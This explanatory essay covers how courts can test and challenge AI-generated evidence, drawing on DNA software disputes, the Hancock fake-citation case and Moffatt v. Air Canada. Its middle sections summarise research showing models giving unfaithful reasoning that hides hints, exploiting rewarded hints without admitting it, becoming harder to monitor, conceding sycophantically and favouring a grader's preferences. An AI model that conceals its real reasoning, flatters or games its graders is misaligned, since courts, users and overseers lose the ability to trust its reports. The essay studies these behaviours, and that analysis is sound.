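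Judges need some discretion over which prompts must be disclosed, because a lawyer's prompts can reveal confidential strategy. But disclosing only the prompt that produced the evidence may not be enough. A lawyer who tried ten wordings and filed the most helpful answer would look the same as one who asked once, unless the judge could also see the other nine attempts.

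## How can an output be challenged when the system cannot be cross-examined?

An opposing lawyer would want the other nine answers because, like a human expert's earlier reports, they may contradict the evidence in court. In cross-examination, lawyers also ask what an opinion rests on, whether the expert has a reason to favour one side, and what the expert will concede. A face-search program can't answer such questions, and a chatbot's answers may be false. But for each kind of question, the other side can look for similar information by examining the machine's records or testing the machine itself.

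| What the lawyer tests | Question to a human expert | Counterpart for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | What did you examine, and how did you get from there to your conclusion? | Audit records of the inputs, version and settings; the source code |
| Bias | Who pays you, and do you usually help the same side? | Independent testing, for example under a research licence, to see whom the errors hurt |
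| Consistency | Have you given a different answer on similar facts? | All earlier runs, repeated runs, and a rival system's answer on the same data |
| Concessions | Would you change your mind if this fact were different? | A new run with that fact changed |

Anyone with access to a program can change one fact in its input and see whether the output changes. A human expert who has already reached a conclusion, and knows which side it helps, can only guess what she would have thought if that fact had been different. Roth adds in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that a program's code does not necessarily change from case to case, so experts can test it before trial. Unlike a good cross-examination of an eyewitness, which helps only one defendant, a good test can therefore help many.

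### Which test suits which machine?

In her 2017 article, Roth proposes letting the opposing party run a program before trial using assumptions that fit that party's account of events, and giving it the results of every earlier run on the same evidence. American prosecutors already have to hand over certain earlier statements by their witnesses, but at least two courts have held that this duty doesn't cover computer output. Lawyers could attack a machine's credibility by showing that its outputs were inconsistent or that a programmer had been paid to build the software for one party. Roth suggests that some machine evidence might need corroboration, as confessions and accomplices' testimony do in some courts.

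How useful access to a system is for challenging its output depends on the terms. Cybergenetics has let criminal defendants try its DNA analysis software, TrueAllele, but only for a limited time and without the source code. A scientist testing the program under a research licence would need permission to enter her own samples, use the same version as in the case and publish her results even if they were unfavourable.

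Welton (2024), in *Meaningful Machine Confrontation*, argues that the right remedy depends on how the machine works. Pennsylvania prosecutors used a report from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that listens for gunfire, to show that Angelo Weeden had fired a gun twice. An appeal court said nobody could cross-examine the report's author because a computer had generated it. Welton replies that the court could have given Weeden the program's error rates or let him question its programmers. According to press reports Welton cites, one Massachusetts police station found that ShotSpotter worked less than half the time, and employees routinely changed its results when police asked.

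ShotSpotter was trained on examples to recognise gunfire, so Weeden would have learned little from its code. For such systems, Welton recommends examining the error rates and training data, and "tinkering", which means trying different inputs to see what comes out. Source code is more useful for programs whose rules people wrote by hand. If the code is very large, questioning a programmer may be cheaper than hiring someone to read it, and software companies keep records of who wrote each line. Maintenance logs are most useful for devices whose sensors wear out.

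The operator is the best person to question about choices that logs capture poorly, such as how an officer brightened a blurred photograph before a face search. Operators can also hide choices after a search. In a New York case, prosecutors disclosed a face-recognition program's top 13 possible matches but withheld the other 230.

Welton wrote partly for public defenders who can afford only one or two of these remedies. The scheme is a sensible guide to where to start, but many systems need more than one remedy. For example, a face search uses a learned network, which needs testing, and a match threshold, which somebody chose and should have to defend.

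### The fight over TrueAllele's code

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding another. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along his route. Traditional DNA analysis linked him to the mask but could not handle the samples from the guns. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program identified Pickett as a source of DNA on the revolver. At a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the program, his lawyers asked to see its source code before cross-examining its creator, Perlin.

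Perlin replied that the code was a trade secret, valuable to at least ten groups with similar software. He also said it was useless to the defence, because it had about 170,000 lines of dense mathematics and a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish. Anyone who doubted the program, he said, could test it online instead. The company offered an inspection, but the expert would have had to work under video surveillance, take notes only by hand, and accept an automatic $1 million fine for any breach.

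In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ruled for the defence. It reasoned that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information, not to hide relevant facts from a criminal defendant. A protective order, which limits who may see the code and what they may do with it, could serve both interests. Defendants must show a particular need for access, and the judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's secrets, and anything else relevant to the case.

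Secrecy was the weaker of Perlin's arguments. Pickett's lawyers had already proposed barring any expert with a stake in competing software, and the state's Attorney General conceded that disclosure would not harm the prosecution. Courts in other states had nevertheless protected the code, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

The argument for testing is stronger, but the existing tests had gaps. Of 36 validation studies, only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of those and had advised on the seventh. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, told the court that the software version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the prosecution cited.

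### What can an expert learn from code?

New York City's medical examiner used a DNA program called FST in thousands of prosecutions. When a federal judge made its code available, a reviewer found that the program dropped some genetic locations from its calculation if certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. It did this without alerting the user, and its published descriptions left out the step. A dropped location might have favoured the defendant. FST had passed several validation studies, though its developers may have added this step after one of them.

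Reading the code can reveal a hidden rule that testers had no reason to look for, and testing can reveal mistakes that readers miss. The judges in *Pickett* relied partly on the fact that errors in STRmix had affected sixty Australian cases. They credited independent code review with finding these errors, but later accepted the prosecution's point that testing had found them first. STRmix (2021) published a response saying that some of what Pickett's supporters had told the court about its program was incorrect.

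A challenger who finds errors still has to show that they matter. An expert who reviewed the code of the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine, counted 19,500 errors but thought that only nine could affect a reading. New Jersey's courts kept using the results and ordered changes to the software.

In a later murder case, *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Superior Court of New Jersey, 2025), the defence had access to the STRmix software. Nathan Adams, the software expert who had argued for access in *Pickett*, had three days to review it. He could not get a copy to run, so he could not confirm that he was reading the version used in the case. The judge found that he had not asked the developers for enough help, since another defence expert with a similar problem had contacted them and solved it. Adams criticised how the developers had documented and checked their work but could not name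 a specific place where the code was unreliable. After twelve days of testimony and argument, the judge admitted the STRmix results.

Code access is still useful after the ruling, since even a review that finds no problems is informative. But an expert needs a working copy of the exact version and enough time to connect anything odd in the code with the result in the case.

Source code reveals less about a trained network than about a program whose rules were written by hand. The code of a face-search program might show that it shrinks every photograph to a small square, which could erase a scar, and it would show any match threshold a programmer had set there. It would not show which differences between faces the program had learned to treat as important. Welton notes that face recognition has done worse on Black and Asian faces mainly because white people are overrepresented in the training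 photographs, not because programmers wrote racial assumptions into the code. An expert can't read the network's weights like instructions, but she can test the frozen program on as many faces as she likes.

Comparing rival systems requires no access to anybody's code. In a federal gun case, *United States v. Anderson*, Cybergenetics ran five publicly available DNA programs on the same data. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, written by the company's own expert witness, lists their likelihood ratios:

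| Program | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| likeLTD 5.5 | 1.71 thousand |
| Lab Retriever | 2.30 thousand |
| LRmix | 111 million |
| likeLTD 6.3 | 2.56 trillion |
| EuroForMix | 17.2 trillion |

The article emphasises that every program connected Anderson to the gun, and that the two most powerful ones agreed with TrueAllele's figure in the trillions. This is good evidence that the link was not an artefact of TrueAllele. But the highest ratio, 17.2 trillion, is about ten billion times the lowest, 1,710. If the other evidence made the odds 100,000 to one against Anderson's DNA being on the gun, the lowest ratio would leave less than a 2% chance that it was there, while the highest would make it practically certain. The lower figures may come from programs that use less of the data, but somebody has to explain that to the jury.

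### Questioning a system that can answer

Roth suggested in 2017 that courts might one day let lawyers question machines capable of answering. A lawyer could ask such a machine to clear up an ambiguity, consider a hypothetical or explain an inconsistency. Anyone can now question a chatbot this way, sometimes usefully. For example, a chatbot may list a possibility that its first answer left out when it is asked what else could have caused a patient's injury, and a doctor can then look for signs of it in the records.

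Asking the system how it reached its first answer is much less useful, because the reply is a new output and may only describe how such conclusions are usually reached. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the total while another computed the last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one, which is the method taught in school and not the one it had used.

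Researchers call stated reasoning "unfaithful" when it does not reflect what produced the answer. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested whether this working is faithful. They asked two models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint pointing to one answer. One kind of hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer. Another told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, and gave the answer found there.

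When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%, after the researchers adjusted the figures for switches that happened by chance. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length did not indicate faithfulness.

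In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned full marks. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Models could easily use these hints without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints complex enough that a model had to work through them to benefit. The models' written reasoning then nearly always showed that they were using the hints. Written reasoning is therefore more informative when a model needs it to solve the problem. This protection is shrinking, however, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve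 hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

In the hint experiments, the researchers caught the omission by changing one thing in the question and comparing the answers. For a lawyer, this method is the most useful part of the experiments because it does not require believing anything the model wrote.

### Answers that please

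When a human expert admits a mistake under pressure, she usually damages her side's case, because she had reasons not to admit it. A chatbot, however, may concede merely because someone objected. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, even when it is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) challenged models' answers by saying they didn't think the answer was right and asking if the model was sure. Claude 1.3, an early model, wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions.

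Newer models may back down less often when challenged, so a lawyer who wants to rely on a concession should measure how well it indicates an error. She could challenge the model on 100 questions it had answered correctly and 100 it had answered incorrectly. If it backed down on 60 of the wrong answers and 50 of the right ones, it would be only 1.2 times as likely to back down after a wrong answer as after a right one. A concession would then be very weak evidence that the original answer was wrong.

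A model may also learn in training to give whatever answers its grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's preference more.

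This does not show how often a finished product would do the same, because developers add safety training before release. But it gives lawyers a reason to ask what a system was rewarded for in training, as they would ask who was paying a human expert. If graders rewarded confident, detailed medical reports, the system may write such reports even when the records don't support them. The developer's training documents and tests on known cases are better sources on this than the model, which may also have learned to answer questions about its training in ways that please graders.

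### Don't human experts rationalise as well?

People also give reasons that did not drive their decisions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Likewise, a handwriting examiner who knows which answer the police expect could see forgery in a shaky line and sincerely believe that the line alone persuaded her.

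This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only machines give unfaithful reasons, but it is a poor reason to trust a machine's reasons, because it counts equally against trusting the examiner's. Roth's *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* similarly argues that evidence law relies too heavily on cross-examination, even for human experts whose methods could be tested. Courts have begun to ask for such tests. Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Supreme Court Orders Plenary Hearing Before Special Adjudicator* reports that the court ordered a full hearing on fingerprint comparison even though judges had accepted it for a century, partly because researchers have since measured how often examiners make mistakes.

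A human expert can lose her reputation, or go to prison for lying under oath, so she has reasons to be careful that a chatbot lacks, and its explanations may deserve less trust than hers. But a chatbot is much easier to experiment on. If a police officer's remark might have influenced its judgment of a signature, a tester can show it the same signature in a new session without the remark. This takes a few seconds, and it wouldn't work with a human expert because she would remember what the officer said.

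### A disputed signature

Suppose a bank sues Maria for a debt, relying on a guarantee that appears to carry her signature. She says somebody forged it. Her lawyer gives a chatbot a scan of the guarantee and five genuine signatures. It replies that the signature is probably forged, with 90% confidence, because the slant is unusual and the writer hesitated and lifted the pen in the middle of the surname. The judge lets the bank challenge this opinion before deciding whether to admit it.

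The bank should first ask for the image files, the full prompt, the model version, the settings and the records of every other run. The prompt begins "Our client did not sign this guarantee", and the disputed file is named "forgery.jpg". Both are hints like those in the Anthropic experiment, and the chatbot's reasons mention neither. The five genuine signatures are twelve years older than the guarantee, and Maria has developed arthritis since she wrote them, which could have changed her signature.

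Next, the bank checks whether the stated reasons are true of the document. A handwriting examiner puts the original under a microscope and finds that the line in the surname is continuous, and that the gap appeared only in the scan. One of the three reasons is therefore false, whether or not it influenced the answer.

The bank then reruns the same version of the model in new chats, changing one thing at a time. The original prompt and filename produce a verdict of forgery in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 for a neutral prompt and filename, and 4 of 20 for a prompt saying that the client had watched Maria sign. The signature is the same in every run, so most of the apparent certainty came from the wording.

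To find out how reliable the neutral version's answers are, both sides agree on a test before anyone sees the results. They collect 40 signatures that Maria accepts as hers, all written since her arthritis began, and ask volunteers to practise and then forge 40 more. Someone scans them all in the same way and gives them random filenames. For simplicity, the model gets one run on each. It calls 36 of the forgeries forged, but also 12 of the genuine signatures. A verdict of "forged" is therefore about three times as likely for a forgery as for a genuine signature (90% against 30%). If the other evidence left the question evenly balanced, that verdict would raise the chance of forgery to 75%, not 90%. That figure is rough because the test used only 40 signatures of each kind.

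A second company's model also outputs "forged". This helps Maria a little, but the bank can point out that both models analyzed the same poor scan and may have learned from similar examples. The handwriting examiner worked from the original, so her opinion is a more independent check.

Questioning the chatbot is worthwhile only now. The bank mentions the arthritis and asks whether it could explain the hesitation, and the chatbot's answer is yes. The bank should not present this as a confession, since the chatbot might have given the same answer to almost any suggestion. But the examiner can compare the hesitation with the 40 recent signatures, and if they show the same tremor, the bank has real evidence.

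Maria's lawyer can use the same methods. She can demand all of the bank's runs, in case it kept only the ones that helped its case, and she can object that volunteers are worse forgers than the person who wanted the loan. If the model had called only 2 of the 40 genuine signatures forged, its verdict would have been 18 times as likely for a forged signature as for a genuine one. The bank would then need a better reason to dismiss the result than the false claim about the pen lift.

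## Who answers for an AI opinion that turns out wrong?

Suppose nobody had examined Maria's guarantee under a microscope. The judge believes the chatbot's claim about the pen lift, Maria avoids paying a debt she owes, and the bank discovers the error a year later. The chatbot wrote the claim, Maria's lawyer offered it to the court, and the chatbot's maker had never heard of Maria.

To find out who answers for the error, the bank has to ask who made the claim, who vouched for it by telling others they could rely on it, and who pays or faces discipline if it is false. A doctor who writes a diagnosis both makes the claim and vouches for it, and often bears the consequences if it is wrong. With AI, these may be different parties, as when a chatbot composes a diagnosis, a doctor signs it and a hospital's insurer pays for the mistake.

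It is fairly clear who vouches for what in a reading. A nurse who weighs a patient vouches for having used the scale properly, and the maker vouches for the scale. If both did their jobs, nobody has to defend the number. An opinion may still depend on a disputed choice even when the user and the maker have both done their jobs, so somebody also has to defend that choice. In the Hillary case, the defence at least knew that Buckleton had chosen the drop-in rate and could question him about it.

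### An expert signs for articles that do not exist

In 2024 a political commentator, Christopher Kohls, and a state legislator challenged Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes. The attorney general defended the law with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor of communication. The declaration cited two nonexistent academic articles and gave the wrong authors for a third.

Hancock used GPT-4o to help draft the declaration. According to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025), he typed "[cite]" where he meant to add references later, and did not notice that the model had replaced these placeholders with invented references. He already believed the statements they were meant to support, and one reference should have been to an article of his own. Some of the claims in the declaration therefore came from the model, but Hancock vouched for all of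 them by signing under penalty of perjury.

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's declaration in January 2025. She accepted that the mistake was innocent and did not fault him for using AI in research, but she wrote that his citation of fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She was particularly troubled that he usually checked the citations in his academic articles with reference software and had not done so here. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024), which represented the plaintiffs, had pointed out that he claimed to have "extensively" edited the declaration.

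Provinzino also reminded the attorney general's lawyers that they cannot delegate their duty to check what they file. She suggested that the lawyers may now have to ask witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified its output. *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence* applies lawyers' professional rules to the same problem, including the rule against knowingly offering false evidence.

The error damaged Hancock's credibility, but the state still got the ruling it wanted. Provinzino refused to block the law, and Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, upheld that decision because Kohls had no standing to sue and the legislator had waited more than 16 months.

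NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that a federal court excluded a plaintiff's expert in August 2026, a month after sanctioning the plaintiff's lawyer for dozens of inaccurate citations. Mealey's' *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026) puts the lawyer's sanction at $3,000. The plaintiff, a nurse in Tacoma who said the Army had court-martialled her after she took tainted supplements, lost her whole case. She might have lost even with a better report, but she had more at stake than the people who should have checked it.

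Not every judge excludes such experts. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes a ruling that kept the opinions of a Dr. Sawyer, who had also cited sources invented by an AI tool, because his opinions otherwise came from a reliable method. The judge thought the false citations might justify an award of costs and questions at trial. That approach makes sense when the opinion is sound without the false citations and a jury will hear the expert questioned about them. Provinzino was deciding an early motion from written declarations, so she had more reason to care whether she could trust what an expert had signed.

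### Adopting an output or repeating it

An expert adopts an AI system's output if she has checked it well enough to defend the conclusion without mentioning the AI, and only repeats it if she believes it just because the system produced it. Repeating a reading can be harmless, as when a doctor quotes a potassium level from a laboratory that vouches for its test. But when an expert repeats an AI system's opinion, there may be nobody who can defend it. *Smith v. Arizona* involved a similar problem, since the expert's opinion depended on an absent analyst's notes.

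*Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools USA, Inc* (Brown, 2025) involved an expert on how to fasten an axe's head to its handle. He wrote his report using decades of experience in manufacturing and engineering, then asked ChatGPT to confirm it. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* explains that the judge let him testify because there was "little risk" that ChatGPT had impaired his judgment.

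The opinion was clearly the expert's own, but consulting a chatbot last is a weak check, since it may agree with whatever conclusion it is shown. It would be a pity if experts concluded that AI is acceptable in court only when it changes nothing. An engineer might ask ChatGPT first, learn of a way the handle could fail that she had overlooked, and then test it on real axes. Her conclusion would be just as easy to defend and probably better.

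Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026) reports that defendants in a San Francisco copyright dispute argued that a witness was no expert because he had asked ChatGPT whether an AI model memorised works and then parroted its answers. Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports the opposing argument, apparently from the same dispute, that using a language model for testing is no reason to exclude an expert. Both arguments could be right about different witnesses. A witness could vouch for a language model as a chemist vouches for a test if he had first tried it on passages of known origin and counted its mistakes, but not if he had only asked for its opinion.

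### Air Canada and its chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the reduction within days, and was still arguing with the airline the following February.

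In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to double-check one part of the site against another. Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

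Hancock had a duty to check what the machine wrote, and Moffatt did not. The difference is fair because Hancock was asking a court to rely on him, while Moffatt was a customer whom Air Canada had invited to rely on its website.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* has limited weight as a precedent. In a mailing-list exchange reproduced in Low (2024), Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. It was also an easy case, because the airline wrote its own refund policy and so knew the right answer.

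An AI opinion can be wrong even when everyone has taken reasonable care. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic chatbot thoroughly, explains its limits and monitors its mistakes. Under a rule like the tribunal's, a patient harmed by one of the remaining errors might get no compensation. A legislature could make the hospital pay for every wrong diagnosis, whether or not the hospital had been careless, but courts would then have to decide which diagnoses were wrong when good doctors disagreed.

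The possible candidates can vouch for different things:

| Candidate | What it can vouch for | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who adopts the output | The conclusion in this case, if she has checked it | Reputation, income, sometimes liberty |
| Organisation that deploys the system | Its choice of system, its instructions to users, and its monitoring | Money and customers |
| Developer | How it trained and tested the system | Money and customers |
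| The system itself | Nothing | Nothing |

A developer can measure how often its model invents references and is best placed to reduce that rate, but it cannot vouch for a particular declaration it has never seen. If a court fined the chatbot itself, some person or company would have to pay.

### Does trust need somebody who can take responsibility?

Koskinen thinks that opaque AI leaves a gap in scientific trust that testing cannot fill. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they have neither the time nor the expertise to check. This takes trust and not just reliance, because a colleague who invents data betrays them in a way that a broken instrument cannot. Scientists can still use instruments they don't understand, because they can trust the people who built them, just as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers. But not even the developers of a large neural network can know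 everything relevant to how it reached a result. Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the network, so scientists cannot trust its developers in the way they trust the builders of other instruments.

One possible fix is to treat the scientist and the AI as a single agent, with the scientist monitoring the AI's work. Koskinen replies that a scientist would probably notice if an image classifier labeled a seagull a toaster, but could miss an equally serious error that looked more plausible.

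In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) objects that people can take responsibility for things they do not fully understand. Parents are liable for damage done by a three-year-old, whose brain is more complex than any AI. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either, so Koskinen's standard would rule out trusting them too. Peters thinks it is enough for developers to design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. He also worries that Koskinen's view gives developers an excuse.

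In a rejoinder that Peters quotes, Koskinen denies this, arguing that developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building a tool, and may have to pay for its outputs, even if they cannot take "informed epistemic responsibility" for its workings.

This distinction weakens the example of the child. A parent who pays for a window the child broke is not vouching for what the child says. Peters's point about human minds is stronger, because a researcher's account of how she classified an image may also be incomplete. But she can usually state her criteria, and colleagues can apply them to the same image. Peters replies that explanation tools can show which features influenced an AI's classification, and that responsibility can come in degrees.

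*Of opaque oracles* offers a simpler answer, using the example of AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It requires only that trustworthy researchers have properly tested the network's reliability for the task. They can vouch for the tests without understanding the network. This is convincing for AlphaFold2, because laboratories can measure protein shapes independently. It helps less when a network has learned a contestable judgment from its training data, such as how much weight to give a past arrest, because nobody can defend that weight without knowing what it is.

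### A certificate or no verdict

In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) proposes requiring an AI system to show its grounds before it gives a verdict. In areas such as law, health and public policy, it could answer yes or no only with a certificate that auditors can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it would have to return "Undetermined" and give the reason. The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that mathematicians may assert a statement only when they have constructed a proof of it.

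Jülich imagines a cabinet secretary who has leased government oil reserves to companies on generous terms, amid rumours that their executives gave him money. A citizen asks a chatbot whether he is seriously corrupt. Under the chatbot's published standard, the record must show that he held office, awarded the leases, gave favourable terms, received a benefit, and gave the terms in exchange for it. The benefit must also be worth at least $500,000.

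At first, the available records show that the benefit was worth between $300,000 and $800,000. The threshold falls within that range, and other elements also lack evidence, so the chatbot returns "Undetermined". Then a congressional committee finds that payments bought the favourable terms, and new records show that the benefit was worth between $760,000 and $840,000. Every element now has support, so the chatbot may answer yes.

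The citizen can accept all this evidence and still ask who chose $500,000, and why. The proposal's best feature is that it brings this contestable judgment into the open. The institution that set the threshold must defend it. Jülich does not claim that the certificate is responsible for anything, and the certificate cannot show that the committee was honest.

A denial is harder to certify than an accusation. Evidence that one payment was innocent does not rule out a corrupt one, so an honest official might remain "Undetermined" for years, which could look suspicious. Jülich suggests that the chatbot also answer narrower allegations, each about a particular act and payment.

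Jülich also proves that a system that could give a yes or no with a valid certificate in every case it covers would be a procedure for deciding all those cases. Where no such procedure exists, the designers have to allow "Undetermined", issue some verdicts without certificates, treat missing proof as disproof, or stop covering the hard cases. A low rate of "Undetermined" is therefore not necessarily a good sign, because the designers may have excluded the hard cases.

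### How many useful answers would be lost?

Jülich accepts that systems would answer fewer questions but does not estimate how many fewer. The loss could be large when a claim has several parts. If a system could certify each of the six elements of corruption in 90% of true cases, independently of the others, it could certify all six in only about 53% of them (0.9⁶).

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much harm wrong answers do. Suppose a medical chatbot answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. With certificates it answers only 400, of which 396 are right. The rule prevents 96 wrong answers and withholds 504 right ones. If an answer of "Undetermined" is worth nothing to the user, the rule is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 5.25 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That could easily be true of accusations of corruption. It is less likely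 for a doctor who wants a second suggestion and will check it anyway.

"Undetermined" may still be useful if it comes with a list of missing evidence. But Jülich would not let a system avoid the rule by writing "it is likely that", if readers would take that as a verdict. This is a serious restriction in medicine, where doctors often have to act on probabilities because they cannot delay treatment until better records arrive. Jülich gives the similar example of a benefits office with a legal deadline, and says institutions need a separate rule for what to do in the meantime. People with sparse or inaccurate records would probably wait most often.

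Certificates would be most useful where checking is easy. A program could look up every reference in a declaration and print only those it found, which would have caught Hancock's invented articles. Somebody would still have to check that each real article supported the sentence citing it.

### What is a signature worth if the signer cannot check?

Hancock could have checked his references, so it was fair to hold him responsible for what he signed. Some other signers can't check what they sign. Suppose a hospital requires a radiologist to sign every report, but its AI program finds hairline fractures that no radiologist can see on the film.

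The hospital can measure whether her signature improves the reports. In a trial that does not affect patients' care, it gives her 1,000 reports, 100 of which later scans have shown to be wrong. If she rejects 10 of the wrong reports and 90 of the 900 correct ones, 90% of the reports she signs are correct, the same as before, so a patient learns nothing about the fracture from her signature. If she instead rejects 80 of the wrong reports and 45 of the correct ones, about 98% of those she signs are correct, and the patient can learn a great deal from it. The trial is worth running even with experienced staff, since Mosby (2026), in *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*, warns experts not to assume that they can spot AI errors "by eye" in their own field.

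If a hospital employee has to sign an AI program's reports but cannot tell which ones are wrong, threatening to punish her for the wrong ones would not help, because she could only sign everything or refuse to sign. Her signature might give an injured patient somebody else to sue, but the hospital could pay compensation without it. Air Canada had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's wrong answer even though no employee had approved that answer. The signature could even make matters worse by moving the blame from the hospital, which chose the program and can replace it, to an employee who cannot replace it.

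The radiologist can still confirm that the film belongs to this patient, that the program's tests included patients of this age, and that nothing in the examination contradicts the result. Her report should list those checks, name whoever validated the program, and state that she could not see the fracture herself. The next doctor would then know to order another scan before operating.

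## Should an AI's verdict replace your own judgment or be weighed with it?

The radiologist who signs for a fracture she cannot see must also decide whether to believe it is there. If the AI program that found it is right more often than she is, she could set her own impression aside, or she could treat the result as strong evidence and weigh it against what she sees. Philosophers call the first policy preemption and the second the total evidence view. They developed both for human authorities such as doctors, and Lange has applied them to AI.

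### The case for setting your own view aside

The idea of preemption comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that a political authority's commands give people reasons that replace their other reasons. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. In her example, which Lackey (2018) discusses in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the rule against being in a hurry. Zagzebski holds that someone who learns what an authority believes should likewise adopt that belief and stop using her own reasons on the question, though she still has them.

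The main argument for letting an authority's verdict replace your own judgment starts from error rates. Suppose the authority makes fewer mistakes than you do, and you make up your own mind before giving its answer some extra weight. You then make mistakes only as often as the authority does when the extra weight changes your mind, but at your own higher rate when it doesn't. Raz concluded that you can match the authority's accuracy only by following it every time.

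Suppose a homeowner asks an AI program whether an old ash tree that leans towards her house is safe to leave standing. Assume that half of such trees are safe, that the program judges 90% of them correctly and she judges 70% correctly, and that their errors are independent. Over 1,000 trees, they would disagree on 340, and the program would be right on 270 of those. If she always followed the program, she would be right 900 times. If she overruled it in the half of the disagreements where she felt most strongly, and the strength of her feeling was unrelated to whether she was right, she would be right only 800 times.

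Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats did better than people. The task was to predict whether a red or a green light would flash, and green came up 75% of the time. The rats always chose green and were right 75% of the time. People chose green only 75% of the time, so they were right about 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited version of preemption in *Epistemic Authority* with a different argument. Learning what an authority believes usually gives you reason to think the authority has evaluated your evidence better than you did. If the program has already taken the tree's lean into account, the homeowner should not count it against the tree again.

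Arnon Keren argues that trusting a speaker means lowering your guard, and that someone who still weighs her own reasons has not lowered it. Jäger (2022) replies in *Epistemic Authority* that people can lower their guard partly, and that Keren doesn't show when it is rational to lower it completely. The argument also fits AI poorly, because it concerns a speaker who invites you to take her word, and nobody vouches for a chatbot's answer in that way.

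### The same answer with a different confidence

Lackey answers the track-record argument by pointing out that you can follow an authority every time without discarding your own reasons, because the authority's view may outweigh them in each case.

The arithmetic supports her. If a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, a source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds on its answer by 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1), and one that is right 70% of the time multiplies them by about 2.3 (0.7 ÷ 0.3). When the homeowner and the program agree, the odds on their shared answer are 21 to 1, or 95%. When they disagree, the odds on the program's answer are about 3.9 to 1, or 79%. She should accept the program's answer either way, so she will be right 900 times in 1,000, the same as if she had ignored her own opinion.

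Her opinion does change how sure she should be. If she ignores it, she will be 90% sure about every tree. If she weighs it, she will be 95% sure about 660 of them and 79% sure about the other 340, and she will know which trees need a second opinion.

Suppose she can hire a specialist to settle the matter by drilling into the trunk for £300, and a wrong decision costs £2,000 on average. If she relies on the program alone and is 90% sure about every tree, drilling prevents an expected loss of £200, which is less than the fee, so she never orders it. If she also weighs her own view, drilling prevents an expected loss of about £410 when she and the program disagree and only £90 when they agree. She then orders it only when they disagree, and her average cost per tree, including mistakes, falls from £200 to £162.

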